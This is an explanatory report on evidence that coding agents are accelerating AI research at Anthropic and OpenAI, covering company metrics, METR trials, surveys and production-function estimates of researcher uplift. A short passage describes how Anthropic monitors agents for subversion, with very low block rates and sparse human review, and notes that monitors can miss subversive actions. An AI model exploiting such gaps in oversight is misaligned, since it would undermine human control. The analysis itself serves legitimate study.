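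A share of tasks also doesn't show how much those tasks matter. Deciding what the next large training run should contain can affect progress more than hundreds of routine jobs, and the 26 per cent might include very few such decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Anthropic's worry about AI leading the work is that it would make more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

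The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The mid-2027 projection has some basis, because the share of work that Claude leads is rising fast. The projection of near-full automation has much less, because full autonomy was at zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Claude has probably also taken on the easiest tasks first. Todd notes that other methods give similar dates, but those methods have to be judged separately.

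### OpenAI's agents and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives a detailed account of the company's research staff. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, not on OpenAI's computing costs. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

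Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of research output for each day of human work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Agents also work quickly, so a productive agent hour may be worth more than a human hour. The ratio shows that researchers rely heavily on agents, but it doesn't measure how much research the agents produce.

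The heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median researcher, so a minority may account for most of the agent hours. Other researchers could soon follow their example, or the heaviest users could be spending a lot for little extra benefit. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day by November.

Agents' work has also become more varied. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced using Epoch AI's scheme for AI research, which divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share. Plans are much shorter than programs, though, so planning could be a small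 share of the text even if researchers often asked agents for advice on it.

OpenAI's researchers who run experiments were each running more of them in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting code does. The increase accompanied wider use of Codex, but OpenAI's stock of chips also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running.

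The most convincing evidence of change may be the drop in daily posts in an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask colleagues for help with broken experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where these questions have moved. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams held for the same purpose, and one team has stopped holding them. Nobody was trying to score well on these measures, so they're harder to dismiss than counts of lines of code or agent hours. However, they concern troubleshooting, which is among the easier parts of research to hand over.

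OpenAI concludes that agents are speeding up research meaningfully, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers. As agents take over the tasks that are easy to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of the researchers' time and delay the rest of the work.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. For the September report, an AI classifier examined sessions from January to July, judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates rose for most task lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

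OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report gave the following shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

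In seven months, the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. But in October agents still failed or needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher a morning.

The best models had time horizons of 12 hours or more on METR's tests by April, which would suggest a better result. Greenblatt had guessed that horizons were only a third to a half as long on AI companies' internal work, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap is at least that large. The comparison is loose because the models differ, an AI classifier estimated OpenAI's task lengths while METR timed people on many of its tasks, and a researcher may step in on a task that the agent would have finished anyway. But the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

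OpenAI's numbers are also well below Anthropic's 76 per cent, but the gap doesn't show that Claude is far ahead. Both companies count only work that needed no correction, and both use an AI to judge it, but Anthropic grades difficulty by how open-ended a problem is and OpenAI by how long it would take a person. These measures can rank the same problems differently, because a well-specified problem can take a week when an open-ended one takes twenty minutes.

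Results at OpenAI varied even more by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen reports the second figure as a 75 per cent failure rate, which may be too high if some of those tasks succeeded after a person stepped in.

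The low score counts against the idea that agents can take over any work with a measurable goal. Engineers can measure the speed of inference code as easily as that of the small program in Anthropic's speed test, where Claude did well, but inference code also has to fit into a large system. Research engineering at an AI company includes a lot of work like this, so agents have not yet automated coding, even where they write most of the lines.

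The November report divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent use, its cost relative to human labour and how researchers divide their time. The process measures include researchers' own views of AI. The outputs include lines of code changed and the number of experiments, which are outputs only in a loose sense because they aren't the goal of the research. Only one of the outputs, OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, measures how good the models are.

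### The research intern and the automated researcher

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In its September report, OpenAI said it had met this goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

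This goal is less ambitious than it may sound, because the definition sets no success rate and allows people to step in. A system could qualify while failing most of its longer tasks, as long as it completed some with guidance. The October figures are compatible with the claim, but at that level the intern finishes only about one in three four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. An intern with that record would still be useful to a busy team, particularly if the team could run fifty copies at once and keep the best result.

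OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says the system would still work under human supervision. For now, the company says, people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. The evidence for the intern goal is therefore mainly about the automation of coding, the first premise of a rapid takeoff. It gives little reason to expect the automated researcher on time, because an agent could become excellent at assigned tasks without learning to choose them.

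### Why companies publish, and who checks

The companies sell the coding agents whose success they report. Saying that the best engineers hardly write code any more is good advertising, and high spending by a company's own researchers suggests to customers that this is normal. Investors may also like to hear that a company is close to automating its research.

Political aims matter too, because evidence that AI is rapidly taking over AI research strengthens the case for slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic published its June figures together with a call for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier AI. Wheatley notes that the automation index appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI published its September report on the same day as an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,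 hoped for voluntary slowdowns and called for mandatory safety rules. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong. Both companies also published a good deal that weakens their headline claims, including OpenAI's figures on human intervention and Anthropic's warning about lines of code.

Companies can have the opposite incentive in a safety report. In February 2026 Anthropic had to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and finding little automation would support that argument. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. Part of it rested on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was questionable, and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

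METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. Much of the remaining evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself as non-public material that Anthropic relied on.

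Later that year METR got much deeper access. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

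### Proposals for common measures

Even honest figures are hard to compare when each company designs its own measures. Before most of these reports appeared, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They don't expect any single metric to be reliable alone. For example, a rise in the number of important decisions AI makes would be more worrying if the number of faults in AI-made work also rose. Companies now disclose rough counterparts to several of these metrics.

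| Proposed metric | What it could help to show | Closest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether people have moved from coding to directing and checking | A section of OpenAI's November report |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents steer research or only carry it out | Planning is a minimal share of agents' text at OpenAI |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether computing is replacing labour | Agent use relative to labour costs at OpenAI |
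| Researcher headcount | Whether a company needs fewer people | Staffing data that METR saw privately at Anthropic |
| Compute distribution | Which activities a company gives its chips to | One week in July 2026 at Anthropic |
| AI subversion incidents | Whether agents undermine human control | Anthropic's monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of agent actions in August |

The last pair is a loose match, because a monitor can block an action that was only careless or miss one that was subversive. People also see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems handled more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that a separate check flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers.

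Capital share is harder to manipulate than the other measures of automation. A company can easily inflate its count of code, but to raise its capital share it has to shift spending from salaries to computing. If agents replaced researchers' labour, that shift should be visible in the accounts. However, capital share also rises when a company buys more chips for the same researchers, which is one reason to read it together with headcount and time use. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Because this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies could report some of it confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry totals.

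OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In November Pachocki also suggested pretraining loss as a common measure of the models, which shows how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning turns it into an agent. He proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and that none cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

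Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Its chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company can also lower loss with more chips, better data or better ideas, so a loss curve alone can't show how much of an improvement came from agents.

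## How much more do developers and researchers produce with coding agents?

Estimates of how much AI multiplies a researcher's output at a frontier company range from about 1.5 to 4. They come from surveys, economic models and informed guesses, because a proper experiment needs people who agree to do part of their work without AI. METR ran such an experiment in early 2025 with open-source programmers and found that AI slowed them down. When it tried again later that year, so many developers were unwilling to give up AI that METR couldn't trust the results.

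### The randomised trial of early 2025

From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already contributed to. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers, who were paid $150 an hour, completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into several or by writing longer code.

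Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), so they worked at about 0.84 times their speed without AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent, which would be 1.25 times their speed without it. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

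Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They were also unusually hard to help, since they had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew a lot that nobody had written down. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

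The trial is now out of date as a measurement of coding agents. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor with AI features. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon at least eight times as long. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened still matters. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged AI's effect on their work, even after many hours of using it.

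### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, but by early 2026 METR had concluded that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping (METR, 2026).

The returning developers finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits in 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

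Agents such as Claude Code had spread in the meantime, and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working more slowly.

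The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was, which would lower the estimates further.

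Agents also made it harder to measure time, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. However, some developers said the quality of their work depended on whether they used AI, and if the AI-assisted work was worse, the time saved overstates the real gain.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, made a rough estimate of how much the missing tasks matter. In METR's data, AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample. Under that assumption, AI would save about 20 per cent of the time, making people 1.25 times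 as fast.

Even this estimate may be much too low. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. If such tasks never entered the experiment, reweighting the remaining tasks can't show how large the gains were.

### Counting merged pull requests

Researchers can avoid refusals by observing people who choose their own tools, but then they have to use cruder measures. A common one is the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a project.

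Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted merged pull requests at Microsoft, where engineers began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI widely in January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict what early adopters would have produced without the tools. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24 per cent more than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent). The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

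When Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no significant effect, as a sound method should. But the early adopters chose to use the tools, so something else may have raised their output in January. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. The engineers already had an older version of Copilot in their editors, so the 24 per cent measures what agents added beyond that.

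This is far below the eightfold growth in code that Anthropic reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a pull request can contain ten lines or a thousand, and Anthropic's baseline predates Claude Code. More intensive use may also explain part of the gap. Microsoft's engineers merged 50 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them at all. However, people may use agents more in weeks when they have a lot of easy code to write.

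A 19-day loss of access to Claude Fable 5 provided a test of whether stronger models make developers much more productive. A US export-control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, and most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared the GitHub activity of 297 of these users with that of 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points only, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

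The share of pull requests merged had little room to rise, because Fable 5's users were already merging about 93 per cent of theirs before the model came out. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers merged their own work in 95 per cent of cases, so a merge mostly meant that the developer was satisfied.

The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. Across six model upgrades, Hua found that developers who switched merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to 10.2 per cent. This makes a large immediate jump in the number of finished changes unlikely. But a better model might help with bigger or harder changes, and the comparison covered only the weeks just before and after each upgrade. Hua also compared strong models with each other, so the results don't show how much agents add over working without AI.

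### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR also tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff, all from January 2026, and calculated a daily figure for each person:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR estimated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was using several agents. METR then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate, from shortened transcripts, how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the work that succeeded.

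The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR calls them a soft upper bound on how much AI raised these people's productivity, partly because GPT-5 seems to have overestimated the time people would need. METR could check GPT-5 against only 34 human estimates. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most of its errors were overestimates.

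The transcripts also include work, often of low value, that people would otherwise have skipped. One employee looked back at eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. These accounted for roughly 47 per cent of the time all eight would have taken by hand. METR calls the bound soft because staff might also gain from AI in ways the transcripts don't capture, such as chat.

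The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR designed its 2025 trial around one task at a time, so it may have missed gains from working with several agents in parallel. But a sample of seven people is too small to show whether running more agents causes the higher factor, and the extra tasks may be worth less.

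### Asking the workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth because of AI (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. The two can differ because, for example, a researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved days without adding much to the project.

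On one of the value questions, the median respondent reported 2x for March 2026, expected 2.5x by March 2027, and recalled 1.3x for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The trial covered a narrower group, so people in other jobs may really have gained. But 1.3x is close to the speedup that the trial's participants wrongly believed they had.

The sample was far from representative. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents were its own staff or their contacts. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates or overcorrected for them. Seven respondents gave a value of 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

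Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 and got a higher figure. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded much of the optional work. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant.

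During the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. The company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that "productivity uplift" can mean very different things. A 4x gain might mean that AI is as useful as having all employees do everything four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less. It might also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though nobody would have done some of that work by hand.

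Greenblatt considers the first meaning the most informative and guesses that by this definition the gain was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both numbers. If the gain were actually 4 times, he would expect full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

METR's 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how inflated self-reports may be. Its participants thought they were about 1.5 times as fast as they were. Correcting for the same error would reduce the figure of 4 in Anthropic's poll to about 2.7 and the figure of 2 in METR's survey to about 1.3. People who have used agents every day for a year may judge them better than the trial's developers did, so the error in these two surveys could be smaller.

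### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Kwa estimated researcher uplift from behaviour instead of opinion, using the eightfold growth in code per person at Anthropic. He used Greenblatt's first meaning of uplift, in which an uplift of 2 is as good as doing everything twice as fast. This measures only labour, and AI progress also depends on compute.

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. Kwa's inputs are the code a researcher writes and all the researcher's other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The most common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

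Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and b is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code grows by a factor of M while the other work stays the same, dividing the new output by the old gives the uplift U:

U = M^b

Kwa sets the exponent b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable. Eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research.

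The Cobb-Douglas function sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work, at 1. Suppose coding and other work each take four hours of an eight-hour day, and AI makes coding four times as fast. If the researcher needs both in fixed proportions, a day's worth of research now takes one hour of coding and four hours of other work, so output rises to 1.6 times its original level. If code can fully replace other work and the day stays evenly split, output rises to 2.5 times that level. With the Cobb-Douglas function, it doubles.

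Kwa therefore also uses a more general form, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which allows any elasticity:

Y = [b × C^ρ + (1−b) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If researchers divide their time in the best possible way before and after AI, this links the growth in code to the uplift:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. With M at 8 and b at one half, Kwa gets the following results.

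| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor replacement, researchers who code faster spend more of their time on other things, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which frees up a lot of time. When code replaces other work easily, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup can explain the same amount of code.

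Near an elasticity of 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

b(1−b) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ−1)

The first term in the square brackets appears because a higher elasticity implies a smaller hourly speedup. The second appears because a given speedup helps more when researchers can easily replace other work with code. The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, which means about 7.4 times as much code. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that.

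The estimate depends much more on what share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. The Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 1.9 if coding took 30 per cent of their time instead of 50, and rises to 4.3 if it took 70 per cent. Kwa says he is quite unsure of this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

### How much of the extra code counts?

So far the calculation treats all lines of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with code for a large experiment. Kwa assumes that high-stakes code gets only a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3-fold speedup on high-stakes code. This lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66.

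AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa found that the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI made changes about 1.83 times as long with AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and his model with low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. Another comparison from the trial suggests a smaller correction, as Becker and colleagues found that developers using AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. With that figure, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is about 2.3.

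Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that longer code accounts for more than about a factor of two in this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when it began and, in his experience, the newer models are not much wordier. But he concedes that if researchers stop reading the code, it could become bloated without anyone noticing.

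Some code works but has little use. At METR, people have had agents build a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. The CES function already accounts for some of this, because each extra line adds less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such work must have some value if people choose their tasks sensibly. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and a researcher decides it is worth doing, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as important code that would take equally long to write by hand.

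That argument fails if researchers don't spend their time sensibly. They may code more because agents have made it fun, or because their company encourages it. The developers in the 2025 trial could work without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, but they still used it in ways that slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of their mistake to inexperience, which is a less likely explanation at Anthropic. But he expects the problem to grow as coding gets easier, which would make a large increase in code harder to interpret.

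He assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low, because researchers also use AI to read papers, analyse results and write. If AI made this other work 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double what Anthropic's researchers produce, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the report on the 2025 trial, thinks a doubling is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code.

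The Cobb-Douglas formula gives these uplifts for the different assumptions:

| Growth in useful code | Coding took 30 per cent of time | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times, if every line counts | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times, with Kwa's correction for length | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times, as Rush suggests | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Rush's figure and an even split of time give an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. The elasticity matters more when useful code grows this little. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowers the uplift from about 1.7 to 1.5, but with 8 times as much code, the same change raises the uplift slightly.

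Anthropic could narrow the range with data that only it has. It could compare how many lines its engineers and Claude need for the same function, and have people who know the projects judge how much of the new code was worth writing. Records of how researchers divided their time before and after agents arrived would replace Kwa's assumption of an even split and help estimate the elasticity more precisely.

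## Have faster researchers made AI progress faster?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the 19 months before, and it guesses that AI caused most of the speedup. This is the best evidence so far that higher output from researchers speeds up AI progress, the third premise of a rapid takeoff. The speedup is also larger than most estimates of researcher uplift imply, since only part of any uplift turns into better models.

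### Amdahl's law and the review bottleneck

Speeding up one part of a job helps less as the other parts come to dominate. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Suppose researchers spend five days of a ten-day project writing code, two reviewing it and three waiting for experiments. If agents write the code ten times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes five and a half days, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

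Review takes up more than a third of the new project, up from a fifth of the old one, so halving the review time would make the new project 22 per cent faster, compared with 11 per cent for the old one. The Next Web reported that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so something similar seems to have happened there. If the agents' code in the example also took twice as long to review, the project would take seven and a half days, and a tenfold gain in coding speed would make research only a third faster.

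The law is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes the team keeps doing the same work. A team that can write code quickly may write better tests, or try an idea on a tiny model first and avoid a long experiment that would have failed. Production functions allow for this substitution, so most estimates of how much researcher uplift speeds up AI progress use one.

### How much uplift would double AI progress?

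In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiment compute roughly as follows:

speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is researcher uplift, C is how many times more compute researchers have for experiments, and the exponent 0.55 is the weight of labour. If L and C both double, the speed doubles too. If C stays at 1, raising L still increases the speed, but by less and less.

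Kwa derived an uplift of 2.83 from the growth of code at Anthropic and put it into this formula, which gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times the old speed. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

But models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. The formula for overall progress is then

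overall speed = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

An uplift of 2.83 now makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's 3.5 and Greenblatt's 5 therefore differ because they measure different things, not because the two disagree about how much labour matters. Kwa calculated the uplift that would double the speed of research, and Greenblatt the uplift that would double the speed at which models improve. Kwa compared his figure with Anthropic's threshold for a doubling, but that threshold concerns overall progress, so Greenblatt's figure is the better match.

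Greenblatt also mentions two higher figures for the uplift a doubling would take. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. Anthropic wrote in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Greenblatt reads this as 40, because Anthropic's staff poll had given a median of 4.

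Each figure implies a weight for labour. If an uplift of U doubles the speed of progress and all progress is algorithmic, the weight is ln 2 / ln U. If training compute instead contributes a third of progress, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, and the weight is ln 2.5 / ln U.

| Uplift needed for a doubling | Source of the figure | Labour weight if all progress is algorithmic | Labour weight if training compute contributes a third |
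|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Kwa | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 5.3 | Greenblatt | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 8 | AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands it | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 40 | Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Depending on which weight in the last column is used, the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast. At the top of that range, the company's progress would already have been more than twice as fast in spring 2026.

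Greenblatt finds labour weights between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, but he is very sceptical that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of 40. By his formula, an uplift that large would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have meant something less extreme, since it thought its staff had overstated their gains. If the uplift it observed was really between 1.5 and 2, a doubling would need an uplift of 15 to 20, which implies a labour weight of about 0.3. Greenblatt would also accept the figure of 40 if it refers only to answers in a rough poll with no clear link to any definition of uplift.

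These formulas led people to expect modest effects. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 for researcher uplift would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast but AI progress had sped up by only about 15 per cent.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models, commits it to watching for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the policy's July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth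 in compute or other inputs.

In April, Anthropic judged that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. It did not publish how it reached these conclusions. By August, its public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed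 readers better than "less than two".

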